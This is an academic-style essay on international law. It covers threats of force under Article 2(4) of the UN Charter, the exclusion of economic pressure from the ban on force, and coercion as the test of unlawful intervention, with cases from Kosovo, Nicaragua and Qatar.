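On 13 October 1998 NATO issued an activation order for air strikes on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The strikes were to begin in ninety-six hours unless Yugoslavia complied with a Security Council resolution on Kosovo, a Yugoslav province where government forces were fighting ethnic Albanian separatists. Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member, and the Council had not authorised anyone to enforce the resolution. Roscini calls the order a clear example of an illegal threat, and it is hard to see how it could be lawful under the Court's rule. Russia called on NATO to rescind the order. NATO's secretary general said that the alliance had "legitimate grounds" to threaten force and, if necessary, to use it.

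The threat worked for a time. On 15 October Yugoslavia agreed to let NATO aircraft monitor Kosovo, and the next day it agreed to admit observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The Council endorsed both agreements on 24 October. Its members evidently valued what the threat had achieved, but endorsing the agreements did not amount to authorising the threat.

Yugoslav forces later began returning to Kosovo. NATO kept its order in place, and in February 1999 Yugoslavia refused to sign a wider settlement. NATO began bombing on 24 March.

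### What the Court left open about nuclear deterrence

The International Court of Justice did not accept some governments' argument that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. It did agree that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. Whether this breaks Article 2(4) depends, again, on the use the state has in mind. The threat is unlawful if the weapons would be directed against another state's territory or independence, or if their use in defence would "necessarily violate" the requirements of necessity and proportionality. The word "necessarily" makes the second part of the test fairly easy for a nuclear power to pass.

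The judges held unanimously that a nuclear threat must also be compatible with the law of armed conflict. That law forbids weapons that cannot be used in a way that distinguishes between civilians and soldiers, or that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. Britain argued that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. Opponents replied that nobody can contain the effects of a nuclear explosion in space or time, so every use is indiscriminate.

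The Court accepted neither argument. None of the states that defended limited use had told it precisely when such use would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, but said it could not be certain that every possible use would break that law. It also pointed to each state's right to survive and to the long practice of deterrence. The nuclear powers had promised not to use or threaten to use the weapons against Latin American countries that had renounced them by treaty, but several had attached reservations, and no party to the treaty had objected to those reservations.

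The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. The Court said that nuclear threats would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether they would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake.

More judges probably considered most nuclear threats unlawful than the even split suggests. Three of the seven dissenters had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons exists, so they presumably thought the majority had not gone far enough. The president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, insisted that the Court was not "leaving the door ajar" to recognising such threats as legal.

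The Court also declined to say whether the policy of deterrence was lawful. Opponents of nuclear weapons saw the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 as evidence of a customary ban. The nuclear powers and their supporters replied that circumstances justifying an attack had not arisen. Because states were "profoundly divided" on this question, the Court could not find the shared legal belief that customary law requires.

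The American judge Stephen Schwebel, who dissented, gave an example of a nuclear threat that he thought plainly lawful. In January 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, met Iraq's Tariq Aziz and, in his own words, "purposely left the impression" that chemical or biological attacks could bring nuclear retaliation. Iraqi officials later said that an American warning had made them hold back their chemical and biological weapons. Under the Court's rule, a threat is not lawful just because it works. The retaliation would have had to be necessary, proportionate and able to spare civilians, and Baker left its target and size too vague for anyone to tell whether it would have met those conditions.

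The same difficulty affects deterrence in general. Nuclear powers keep their plans vague on purpose, which also protects them from legal scrutiny. It would be fairer to expect a state that relies on a nuclear threat to describe at least one realistic use that the law would allow. The states before the Court did not do this.

Smith concludes that nuclear threats are always unlawful. She can cite a treaty that 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, which bans nuclear weapons and threats to use them. The UN Human Rights Committee also declared in 2018 that threatening to use nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life. But her conclusion depends on the claim that every use would be illegal, which the Court declined to accept. The treaty also binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear power has joined.

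### Sadurska's case for tolerance

Eight years before the Court's opinion, Romana Sadurska saw no reason to assume that a threat is unlawful whenever the force would be. She argued that the Charter's main purpose is to preserve peace and security rather than to free states from outside pressure, and that it bans force because force can cause instability, war and massive abuses of human rights. In her view, threats usually do much less damage, and a threat may even be "an economical guarantee against open violence".

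Sadurska did not want to excuse every threat. According to Roscini's summary of her article, she found that governments tend to accept threats that protect a state's security, as long as the target's people remain free to choose their own government. Governments also tend to accept threats that enforce a right someone has denied. They expect the threatening state to be prudent and to weigh the community's interests along with its own.

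The United States made a similar case in the 1990s about governments that repeatedly broke international rules. As Sturchler explains, a successful threat could make a wrongdoer comply without any deaths, and an unsuccessful one would show that diplomacy had been exhausted and force was the last resort. The second half of this argument makes threats too easy to justify, because a threat then counts as useful whether or not it works.

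Iraq provides perhaps the best evidence for Sadurska's view. Several governments that opposed the 2003 invasion were content to let UN weapons inspections continue, although Iraq had admitted the inspectors only under a threat of force. The lawyer Nigel White suggests that these governments arguably accepted a threat made to enforce UN resolutions but rejected the use of force for the same purpose. But a government can welcome the result of a threat without believing that the threat was lawful. White himself had written earlier, with Robert Cryer, that "reluctant tolerance" is not evidence of such a belief.

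Any test that depends on a threat's effects is also hard to apply. Smith points out that it is hard to prove a threat made conflict less likely, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. White and Cryer warn that threats tend to escalate into armed conflict. A government whose threat fails must either back down in public or carry it out, a choice NATO faced in March 1999.

A more basic problem is that Sadurska's approach favours the strong. A threat is most likely to succeed without bloodshed when the target cannot hope to resist, so a law that judged threats by their results would give the most freedom to the states with the most weapons. Yugoslavia, for example, could not have given NATO ninety-six hours to change its policy. In 1938 Germany obtained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia by threats, without a battle. Sadurska's conditions would rule that out on any fair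 reading, but Hitler also claimed to be defending the rights of a German-speaking minority. Where no court can check such a claim, the state making the threat decides for itself whether it meets the conditions.

Roscini replies that her conditions are more political than legal and that the 1996 opinion has disproved her view. The opinion is strong evidence of what the law is, but a weaker answer to her argument about what the law should be, because the Court did not discuss whether some threats prevent violence. The better reason for keeping the rule strict seems to be that a looser one would favor powerful states. Even under a strict rule, other governments can respond more mildly to a threat that prevented a massacre than to one that won territory.

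### How states react to threats

A rule that a court has stated clearly can still have little effect on what governments do. *Threats of Force and International Law*, a book on state practice, observes that states seem to threaten force "with unlimited freedom" despite the ban. Its main example is the crisis of 2017 and 2018, when the United States and North Korea repeatedly threatened each other.

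Roscini thinks such threats are condemned more often than people assume. The Security Council condemned Southern Rhodesia's military threats against Zambia in 1973, and in 1985 it demanded that Israel stop threatening further attacks on Tunisia. Many governments condemned the American and British threats against Iraq in 2002 and 2003. He argues that states often stay silent about a threat because they are protesting against the attack that followed it, and in other cases because they are relieved that no attack came. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, only the Soviet representative in the Security Council called the American blockade and military preparations an unlawful threat.

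These examples show that protests happen, but not how often, because Roscini does not count the threats that nobody condemned. That matters because a rule is said to erode when states let violations pass. Sturchler believes that lawyers could remove some of the uncertainty about Article 2(4) by studying the record of threats between states case by case, as they have long done with the use of force.

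The protests also follow political interests. Britain and the United States condemned Iraq's deployment near Kuwait in 1994 and threatened Iraq themselves a few years later. China told the Security Council in 1998 that it opposed any threat of force in international relations, yet it reserves the right to use force against Taiwan, which it regards as part of its territory. But governments accused of making a threat either deny making it or say that an exception covers it. By arguing this way instead of claiming that the ban has lapsed, they accept that the rule exists.

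A few governments have gone further and defended threats made to enforce international obligations. In 2003 Britain's representative told the Council that the Charter required diplomacy to be backed by a credible threat of force. Because of this minority, Roscini does not think the whole ban on threats has become a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement. He makes an exception for threats of aggression, such as a threat to annex territory, which virtually all states regard as unlawful in any circumstances.

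### Threats to do what one is free to do

The Court's rule makes the legality of a threat depend entirely on the act threatened. This works well for armed force, because the Charter forbids most uses of it. The same rule would forbid far fewer economic threats. A donor that never promised to keep paying for its neighbour's hospitals could lawfully demand almost anything by threatening to stop.

Domestic law is stricter in some cases, making it a crime to threaten something that would be lawful to do. A person who knows that a neighbour has committed a crime may report it to the police, but in many countries it is blackmail to demand money for staying silent.

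## Why economic pressure was left out of the ban on force

A government does not violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter by threatening to stop buying its neighbour's sugar unless the neighbour changes its foreign policy. "Force" in that article means armed force, so the threat is not covered even if the damage is severe. In three negotiations between 1945 and 1970, some governments wanted the law to treat economic pressure like armed force, and each time they lost or settled for something weaker.

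### Brazil's amendment

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed that UN members should also give up "the threat or use of economic measures" wherever these conflicted with the organisation's purposes. The delegates rejected the amendment by 26 votes to 2, as Brosche recounts in *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure against Chile* (1974). Under the amendment, a country could have claimed that almost any hostile tariff conflicted with the UN's purposes, which include friendly relations between nations and cooperation on economic problems.

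The vote does not show why the delegates rejected Brazil's addition, and in the 1960s both sides cited it in support of their position. Governments that wanted a wide ban argued that the delegates had seen no need to mention economic measures because "force" already covered them. Their opponents replied that Brazil would not have proposed the addition if "force" had already covered them. The reply is more convincing, because Brazil's text listed economic measures separately from force.

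Other records of the conference are less clear. The American delegate said that the drafters of Article 2(4) wanted an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition" without loopholes, and Brosche concludes that the drafting history does not entirely exclude economic coercion. But the delegate was explaining the words "or in any other manner", which extend the ban to further ways of using force and don't make a trade embargo a use of force. The view that force includes economic coercion has better support in a committee report from the conference, which stated that the Charter did not authorise states acting alone to use force "or similar coercive measures". But "similar" may mean measures close to armed force, such as a naval blockade.

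### What "force" means

The preamble to the Charter of the United Nations (1945) provides that "armed force shall not be used, save in the common interest", but Article 2(4) refers only to "force". Supporters of a wide ban inferred that the drafters had left out "armed" on purpose. Article 44 weakens this inference because it also uses "force" alone, yet plainly concerns the troops that members supply to the Security Council.

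The narrow reading also fits the Charter's other rules better. Article 51 permits self-defence only against an armed attack, and it would be odd if the ban and its main exception dealt with different kinds of conduct. Pobjie (2024), in *Elements of ‘Use of Force’*, also argues that Article 2(4) exists mainly to keep the peace, whereas economic pressure affects a state's equality and freedom of choice, which the rule of non-intervention protects. This argument is less conclusive, since Article 2(4) itself mentions political independence and, as Brosche points out, a country can lose its independence without any use of armed force.

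Dictionaries don't settle the matter either. Pobjie finds that the ordinary meaning of "force" is physical strength or violence, but Brosche consulted dictionaries too and thought the word allowed both readings in English, French, Spanish and Russian. When a treaty's text remains ambiguous, the general rules of interpretation let lawyers turn to its drafting history, and Pobjie concludes that the vote against Brazil decides the question. Much of the modern rule therefore rests on a vote taken before most African states were independent, and their governments later complained that they had had no chance to influence it.

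Pobjie thinks a state can use force without firing a weapon. She focuses on the physical effect, so a state might use force by diverting a river or spreading fire across a border. In her view, economic pressure remains outside the ban because it is a non-physical form of coercion.

In 1974 the General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression that includes a blockade of another state's ports by armed forces. The definition does not mention embargoes, though an embargo can cause the same shortages. One reason to treat them differently is that a blockading navy uses warships to stop other countries from trading with the port, while a state that imposes an ordinary embargo only stops its own trade. That difference may matter little to people who cannot buy medicine, and developing countries made a similar argument in the 1960s.

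### Why many governments wanted a wider ban

In 1963 the General Assembly set up a special committee of twenty-seven states to work out the main legal principles of friendly relations between countries. It held six sessions between 1964 and 1970 and argued about the meaning of "force" at each one. India, Ghana, Nigeria, Yugoslavia, and the Soviet Union and several of its allies wanted the word to cover economic and political pressure.

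They argued that economic pressure could be as dangerous to a developing country as an army and could achieve the same illegal results. Many of these countries depended on exporting a single crop or mineral, so one large customer could ruin them by buying elsewhere. They said that as war became less likely, industrial countries were using their wealth to impose their will on weaker states. A ban on armed force alone left rich countries their main means of coercion and prohibited one that few poor countries could use effectively against a great power.

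Supporters of a wider ban also argued from consent. If relations between states are supposed to rest on the free agreement of equals, it should not matter whether a state obtains another's signature with bombers or by cutting off credit. This is a strong moral argument, but unless its supporters can say which kinds of economic pressure destroy free agreement, it also condemns ordinary trade between rich buyers and poor sellers, who are never equal in bargaining strength. Nobody on the committee wanted to abolish that trade.

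The two camps did not divide strictly by wealth. In 1964, Argentina, Guatemala, Lebanon and Venezuela joined the United States and Britain in reading "force" as armed force, though Pobjie lists Venezuela among the supporters of a broad reading by 1970. Mexico favoured a broad reading in principle but hesitated to apply it to economic pressure because it feared the consequences for the law of self-defence.

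### Why Western governments refused

Western governments said that politics and economics are so mixed in foreign relations that nobody could separate forbidden pressure from ordinary policy. A country might raise a tariff both to protect its farmers and to annoy a rival. If such measures counted as force, any government that lost a sale or a loan could accuse the other side of breaking the Charter. No one had offered a satisfactory definition of economic pressure that would limit such claims.

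Some pressure is also useful. Brosche, who was sympathetic to the developing countries, mentions the American pressure on South Vietnam to sign an armistice and the pressure from both superpowers that ended the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. A ban on all political and economic pressure would have covered these efforts too. Western delegates did concede that one could distinguish pressure aimed at another state's political independence from measures that merely followed from economic needs. This concession later made a compromise possible.

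The most serious objection was that if an embargo counted as a use of force, a country under embargo might claim a right to respond with its army in self-defence. A rule intended to protect weak states could then give strong ones a new excuse for war. Supporters of the wide reading replied that states had not yet clearly defined the conditions of self-defence, so no argument could rest on them. A better answer available to them was that a state can consider an embargo a violation of Article 2(4) without calling it the armed attack that self-defence requires.

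That answer is legally sound, but governments under pressure don't always reason so carefully. In November 1973, when Arab states were withholding oil from the United States, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned that his country might have to retaliate, but didn't say how. Saudi Arabia's oil minister, who evidently thought an armed response possible, replied that his country would blow up its own oil fields if the Americans tried to use military force. If the embargo had counted as force under the law, the United States would have had a legal argument, even if a poor one, for an armed response.

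Opponents of a wide ban also objected to how its supporters sought to obtain it. Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter needs the approval of two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Reinterpreting "force" in a committee would have avoided that requirement. The opponents assumed that the word already had a settled meaning, which was the point in dispute, but it was reasonable for states to ask that a change of this size go through the amendment procedure.

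### The Vienna conference

The same dispute arose over treaties. In the 1960s the International Law Commission drafted a rule that a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Some members wanted the rule to cover other pressure as well, such as a threat "to strangle the economy of a country". The Commission could not agree, so it tied the rule to the principles of the Charter and left the question of what counted as force to later practice.

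Governments met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 to turn the draft into a convention. Nineteen of them proposed adding "including economic and political pressure" after "force". Ten of the sponsors were African, six were Asian, and the other three were Bolivia, Ecuador and Yugoslavia.

Western delegates answered that the amendment would endanger the stability of treaties in general. Suppose a poor country lets another country's companies mine its copper under a treaty that also provides a loan. If a later government could cancel the treaty because its predecessor had been desperate for the money, few lenders would offer such terms again. The American delegate argued that investors would see greater risks and charge more, so the amendment would hurt the countries it was supposed to help. He had a point about future loans, but his argument did little for a country that had already signed a bad treaty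 under pressure.

Brosche believes the amendment would have won a clear majority, but its opponents warned that many delegations would not support a convention containing it, and the sponsors decided not to ask for a vote. This warning was also a form of pressure. But the Western states were only threatening to stay out of a treaty they had no duty to join, and even a strict rule against coercion would have to leave governments free to do that.

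The conference instead adopted a separate declaration, by 102 votes to none with four abstentions. It "solemnly" condemned the use of military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty, but only where the pressure violated the equality of states and their freedom of consent (Final Act, United Nations, 1969). The delegates did not specify which economic pressure would do so. They also did not provide that a treaty obtained in this way would be void, although the sponsors had wanted a legal consequence. A resolution asked governments to publicise the declaration.

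Four of the amendment's sponsors, Algeria, Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic), Kuwait and Syria, were among the ten Arab states that decided in October 1973 to cut oil production every month until Israel withdrew from the territories it had occupied in 1967. Brosche thinks the embargo cast doubt on the credibility of countries that had campaigned against economic coercion. The Soviet Union, which also advocated a wide ban, had withdrawn its development aid from China when their relations deteriorated. Such conduct weakens any claim that these states already regarded economic pressure as illegal. It does not refute their argument that economic pressure can do as much harm as weapons, and the oil embargo was fairly good evidence for that argument.

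### The compromise of 1970

The special committee on friendly relations broke its deadlock in informal talks, where its members agreed to leave economic and political pressure out of the principle on force and deal with it under non-intervention. A 1964 United Nations report on the committee's first session had already listed economic measures meant to force the sovereign will of another state among the acts that non-intervention might prohibit. The Charter of the Organization of American States contained a similar rule.

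The British delegate conceded that pressure threatening another state's territory or political independence was not necessarily lawful just because it fell outside the principle on force. He said it "might well constitute illegal intervention".

The committee based its wording on a 1965 General Assembly resolution, which passed by 109 votes to none with Britain abstaining. It provided that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights "or to secure from it advantages of any kind". In the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, the "or" became "and". Read literally, the earlier version could apply to a country that used economic pressure only to get a better price for its exports, whereas the later version applies only if the country is also trying to make the other give up control over its sovereign rights.

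The declaration's principle on force does not define force. Economic coercion appears only in the preamble and under the principle of non-intervention. Czechoslovakia objected that a mention in the preamble was not enough. Romania read the forms of coercion named in the preamble as examples of unlawful force, a reading Western states had resisted for six years. Nigeria, speaking for the African states, regretted that the committee had not accepted the "legitimate notion" that force includes economic and political pressure.

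Seventy-nine delegations made statements about the text, and Britain insisted that everyone read the declaration together with those statements. The legal scholar Thomas Bruha calls them "a kind of substitute for votes". For this reason, Pobjie does not treat the declaration as an agreement on the meaning of "force", even though the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Disagreement has faded over non-intervention, the other half of the bargain. Helal reports that states now broadly accept that it covers economic and political means as well as armed ones.

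Because the compromise placed economic coercion under non-intervention, the target could not claim a right to armed self-defence, and the ban on threats in Article 2(4) did not apply. This addressed the Western governments' greatest fear. The developing countries got a written rule against economic coercion that they could cite in later disputes, but the rule depended on the word "coerce", which the committee did not define.

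Brosche tried another argument for a wider ban, based on Article 2(3) of the Charter, which obliges states to settle their disputes by peaceful means. He considered it "beyond doubt" that any kind of economic pressure violates that duty, and quoted an early draft of the 1970 declaration that required states to settle disputes "without the use of any form of pressure". The final text leaves out those words, which suggests that governments were not willing to accept so broad a duty, so the draft counts against his conclusion.

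### Can a severe economic threat be a threat of force?

In 1974 Brosche expected the law to move towards a broader reading of Article 2(4). He thought economic measures with the same results as armed force might already fall within the article in some cases. The law did not move that way. The General Assembly's definition of aggression, adopted the same year, refers to "armed force", and Bruha thinks this wording ended the debate about economic aggression. Pobjie is more cautious, because aggression is only the gravest kind of unlawful force and the definition need not apply to lesser kinds. She still finds that scholars now overwhelmingly support the narrow reading.

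In a 1991 book on Article 2(4), Belatchew Asrat defended the minority view that a "palpable threat of economic measures" should count as an illegal threat of force if it could seriously disrupt a country's trade and drive away investors the country cannot do without. Chile had proposed something similar to the special committee in 1966. Its definition of a threat of force covered any action that gave a state a justified fear of "serious and irreparable harm", and did not mention weapons.

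This view is attractive because it is based on what happens to the target. The immediate damage from China's missile tests near Taiwan was largely economic, and a large trading partner could cause a similar panic by announcing an embargo. It seems arbitrary to forbid one and allow the other if the losses are the same.

Roscini rejects Asrat's view because the delegates at San Francisco voted down Brazil's amendment. Another problem is that, under the International Court of Justice's rule on threats, a threat to impose an embargo can break Article 2(4) only if the embargo itself would be an unlawful use of force. Asrat's proposal would therefore have to bring the most damaging embargoes within Article 2(4), as well as threats to impose them, and this would raise the arguments about armed self-defence that the compromise of 1970 had avoided.

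The size of the loss is also a poor guide to who has done wrong. A country that closes its only coal mine may bankrupt a neighbour that depended on the coal, without demanding anything. A smaller cut in supply, timed to influence an election, may do far less damage but interfere much more with the neighbour's freedom to govern itself.

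## Coercion as the test of unlawful intervention

The leading judgment on coercion between states is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua complained about American support for the contras, the rebels fighting its Sandinista government, and about economic pressure. The Court rejected the economic complaint in one sentence, and lawyers still disagree about why.

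In paragraph 205 of the judgment, the Court said that coercion is the essence of unlawful intervention in matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Coercion is clearest when a state uses force, either by sending its own army or by arming rebels. The Court did not say what else would count as coercion, because it defined only the parts of the rule that it needed for the case.

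### The economic measures against Nicaragua

The United States gave Nicaragua more than $100 million in economic aid between July 1979, when the Sandinistas came to power, and January 1981. Congress had allowed the payments only if the president certified that Nicaragua was not supporting violence or terrorism in other countries. In April 1981 the US government said it could no longer certify this and ended the aid. Nicaragua's finance minister put the loss at more than $36 million a year.

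In September 1983 President Reagan cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90%. Sugar sold at a preferential price on the American market, and the minister estimated the cost of the cut at $15 million to $18 million. Paragraph 244 of the judgment dates the cut to April 1981, as does the reprint by Hofmann, Kokott and colleagues (1993) in *International Economic Law*, but this is probably a mistake, since two other paragraphs give 23 September 1983, the day of Reagan's proclamation.

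The harshest measure came on 1 May 1985, when Reagan declared a national emergency and banned all trade with Nicaragua. He also closed American ports to Nicaraguan ships and stopped Nicaraguan aircraft from flying to or from the United States. Nicaragua also said that the United States had worked to block loans from two international development banks.

Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation of non-intervention. The Court replied, without giving reasons, that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the customary rule. Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, suggests that open disagreement among states about economic coercion, which had already shaped the resolutions of the 1960s and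 1970, most likely influenced the judges.

### Why the embargo was still illegal

Later, in paragraph 276, the Court said that a state need not continue trading with another "longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The United States had such an obligation under a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, which promised freedom of commerce between the two countries and let each country's ships enter the other's ports. On the day it announced the embargo, the United States gave notice to end the treaty, but the treaty required a year's notice. The Court held, by twelve votes to three on each point, that the embargo broke the treaty and was calculated to defeat its purpose.

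The treaty had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court ruled that the United States could not be the only judge of necessity, because the exception did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". It also found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, which the United States had criticised for four years, had become a threat to those interests in May 1985.

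The other economic measures did not break the treaty. Aid was voluntary, and Nicaragua must have known from the start that the aid depended on the president's view of its conduct. The Court thought that the sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that blocking loans had too little to do with the treaty.

| American measure | Customary rule of non-intervention | Treaty of 1956 |
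|---|---|---|
| Support for the contras | Breach | No breach found |
| End of economic aid | No breach | No breach |
| Cut in the sugar quota | No breach | No breach |
| Trade embargo | No breach | Breach |

These results are compatible, because a state can break a promise about trade without committing unlawful intervention. But the embargo is hard to reconcile with the view that illegal pressure on a government's free choices is always coercion. The Court did not call the embargo intervention, even though it was illegal and part of a policy that openly sought to change how Nicaragua's government behaved.

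The order of the judgment may explain this. The Court dismissed the complaint of economic intervention first, examined the treaty about thirty paragraphs later, and did not then consider whether the treaty breach changed its earlier answer. It heard no argument from the United States, which had withdrawn from the case. It ruled only on the measures "here complained of", so the judgment leaves open whether harsher economic pressure could be unlawful intervention.

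### What a state may decide freely

The US Congress had justified support for the contras partly by accusing the Sandinistas of breaking "solemn commitments", including one to hold free elections. If that commitment had been legally binding, the choice of how to hold elections would not have been entirely within Nicaragua's reserved domain. The Court accepted that a state can bind itself on such a matter, but found that the Sandinista junta's 1979 letter to the Organization of American States contained only a political pledge. Even if the pledge had been binding, Nicaragua would have owed it to that organisation, and the United States could not have enforced it by arming rebels. Congress also objected that Nicaragua was becoming a communist dictatorship. The Court answered that a state does not break any customary rule by adopting an ideology.

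As the opening section explained, Helal places in the reserved domain any matter that no international obligation governs. Milanovic thinks hardly anything is now entirely unregulated, so he includes any matter on which international law leaves a state some discretion. The difference matters when a treaty fixes a goal but not the way to reach it. If a country has promised to cut its carbon emissions by half, another party may press it to keep the promise, but the country may still choose between wind farms and nuclear power stations. The boundary also moves over time. In 1923 the Court's predecessor described where it lies as "an essentially relative question", and since then human rights law has probably done more than anything else to reduce what governments may decide alone.

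Two cases of what journalists call hostage diplomacy show why this boundary matters. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because the United States wanted her extradited. China then detained two Canadians, apparently on invented charges, to get her released. Iran detained two British-Iranians to make Britain pay an undisputed debt of £400 million. China and Iran both violated the rights of the people they held. But Canada had discretion over the extradition, whereas Britain had no right to keep the money, so in Milanovic's view only China was interfering in the other state's reserved domain.

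Iran's conduct does not break the rule, even though Britain was under the same kind of pressure as Canada. Milanovic accepts this result because the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 forbids intervention "for any reason whatever", which leaves no room to argue that a particular act of coercion was justified. Governments that want to use sanctions for good purposes therefore tend to insist that sanctions are not coercive, whatever harm they do. Milanovic prefers to admit that sanctions can be coercive and to ask what they are meant to achieve. Trade restrictions meant to make Russia stop its war against Ukraine may well coerce Russia, but the restrictions do not intervene in its affairs, because Russia has no right to wage that war.

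One worry is that any government could appoint itself an enforcer of international law and use measures far out of proportion to the offence. Milanovic replies that the measures must still comply with every other rule, including trade law and human rights law, and that a state which misreads another state's obligations is responsible for its mistake. This only partly answers the worry, because there may be no other rule against a donor suddenly withdrawing aid over a minor breach, and there is often no court to decide who misread the law.

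### Extortion and control

The lawyer Ori Pomson defends the narrowest account of coercion, which covers only what states have specifically agreed to treat as coercion: unlawful force, threats of such force and support for armed rebels. This account fits the 1986 judgment well. Milanovic objects that Article 2(4) already prohibits most of these acts, so the rule of non-intervention would add little. He also thinks a general rule has to apply to methods nobody foresaw. Otherwise governments would need a new agreement for every new kind of cyber operation, and they rarely reach one quickly.

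Milanovic proposes instead that coercion takes two forms, extortion and control. In extortion, a state makes a demand about something in the target's reserved domain and threatens harm if the target refuses, and it may then carry out the threat. The harm need not be related to the demand, so a state might threaten a neighbour's fishing industry to influence its choice of allies. Extortion works by making refusal bad enough that the target prefers to comply.

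In coercion by control, a state takes away the target's ability to carry out its own choice, with or without making a demand. A government that pays for a rebel army in another state deprives that state of control over its own affairs, even if it never sends an ultimatum.

The two forms differ in what each side must intend or know. In extortion, the state making the threat must intend it to make the target comply. A bluff is enough if the target reasonably believes it, as with threats of force. The target of extortion always knows it is under pressure.

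Most of the lawyers who wrote the Tallinn Manual, an academic guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that a state can be coerced without realising it. Intent matters more when one state secretly controls another, because no demand reveals what the controlling state intends. Milanovic says that if the law requires intent, it must be an intent to deprive the target of control over its reserved domain. Germany argues that the rule would be too broad without an intent requirement, and New Zealand would allow lawyers to infer intent from an operation's effects. If intent is required, badly written government software that accidentally disabled another country's election computers would not be intervention, however much damage it did.

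Neither form has to succeed. Extortion may end when the target ignores the threat, gives in at once, gives in after suffering harm, or suffers the harm and still refuses. Milanovic counts all four outcomes as coercion. If only successful pressure were unlawful, a country that withstood it because it had built up reserves or strong cyber defences would have no legal complaint.

### How much harm is enough

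The hardest question about extortion is what kind of threat is serious enough. Milanovic thinks three answers are workable and can be partly combined. The first is the list of agreed cases described above.

Under a second answer, a threat counts as coercion if the threatened act would violate the rights of the target state or its citizens. Lawyers can check this against existing law. The test also makes some threats unlawful for the first time. International law generally bans threats of armed force, but arguably not threats to break a trade agreement or to disable a neighbour's power grid with malicious software. Under this test, such a threat becomes unlawful intervention if it is attached to a demand about the reserved domain, even if the state never acts on it. The drawback is that, apart from these threats, the rule would forbid only what other rules already forbid.

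The third answer is that coercion depends on how severe the harm is, whether or not inflicting it would otherwise be lawful. Powerful states could then no longer avoid the rule simply by choosing measures that no treaty mentions. But there is no agreement on how much harm counts as severe. A draft European Union regulation from 2022, meant to protect member states from economic pressure, referred only to "a certain qualitative or quantitative threshold", which would depend on both the ends and the means. That wording is too vague to help a government much in deciding whether to raise a tariff.

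### Helal's unlawful ends and means

Helal also requires both an unlawful end and unlawful means. The end is unlawful if a state is trying to influence a matter within another state's reserved domain. The means are normally coercive only if they include something that another rule already forbids, so his position is close to the rights-based test. In his view, general international law does not prohibit any of the usual economic instruments, such as boycotts, export controls and asset freezes.

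He rejects any test based on the effect of pressure. Lawyers can rarely prove why a government changed its mind, and such a test would make a mild diplomatic protest coercive if it happened to work. It would also mean that an ultimatum was not coercive if the target defied it. Serbia did not accept Austria-Hungary's ultimatum in 1914, and Egypt rejected one from Britain and France over the Suez Canal in 1956, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither country had faced coercion.

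These objections are convincing against a test of success but weaker against a test of severity, which depends on the harm a state threatens, not on how the target responds. Economists can estimate what an embargo would cost before anyone knows whether the target will give in.

Helal's most original idea is to treat intervention as a composite breach, meaning a violation made up of separate acts, lawful or unlawful, that serve one overall purpose. Suppose a state cuts off aid, offers a large loan and hacks into its neighbour's finance ministry to destroy tax records, all to make the neighbour change its electoral law. Ending the aid and offering the loan would each be lawful alone, but Helal would treat both as parts of one unlawful intervention because the rewards and punishments are meant to work together.

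For this reason Helal criticises the Court for judging the American measures against Nicaragua one by one. On his theory, the end of aid, the sugar cut and the embargo would belong to the same campaign as the support for the contras, which was certainly unlawful, and the whole campaign would be intervention. Nicaragua's lawyers had made a similar argument, but they asked the Court to add together only the economic measures. Helal's criticism is persuasive because a government has to respond to all the measures at once, and it may be able to bear an embargo or a rebellion but not both.

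The theory is less clear about how much of a campaign must be illegal. If one minor breach is enough, a customs officer who wrongly holds up a shipment could turn a lawful trade policy into unlawful intervention. If the unlawful part has to be substantial, someone must decide what substantial means, which makes the theory less precise. The theory also allows a rich state to ruin a poor one as long as it uses only lawful measures.

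### The demands on Qatar

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies stopped trading with Qatar, banned flights and expelled Qatari citizens. They then gave Qatar ten days to accept thirteen demands. Saudi Arabia later signalled that it might dig a canal along the border, which would have turned Qatar into an island.

Milanovic finds that most of the demands clearly concerned Qatar's reserved domain. The allies wanted Qatar to close the television network Al Jazeera, reduce its ties with Iran, shut a Turkish military base and align its political and economic policies with theirs. A few demands, such as the one to stop supporting alleged terrorist organisations, may have fallen outside that domain because states already have obligations on the subject. Including a few legitimate demands could hardly excuse the rest.

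The case closely fits the extortion model. The allies stated their demands and clearly meant the harm to make Qatar agree to them. The measures began before Qatar received the list of demands, which is slightly unusual, but a threat to continue harm pressures a government in the same way as a threat to begin it.

Whether the pressure was serious enough depends on which of the three tests one uses. It would not count under the list of agreed cases, since the allies used no force and armed no rebels. Under the test based on rights, the answer depends on details such as whether a treaty entitled Qatari aircraft to use the closed routes, or whether the expulsions violated the human rights of the people expelled. Under the severity test, it depends on what the measures threatened to do to Qatar, whose only land border is with Saudi Arabia.

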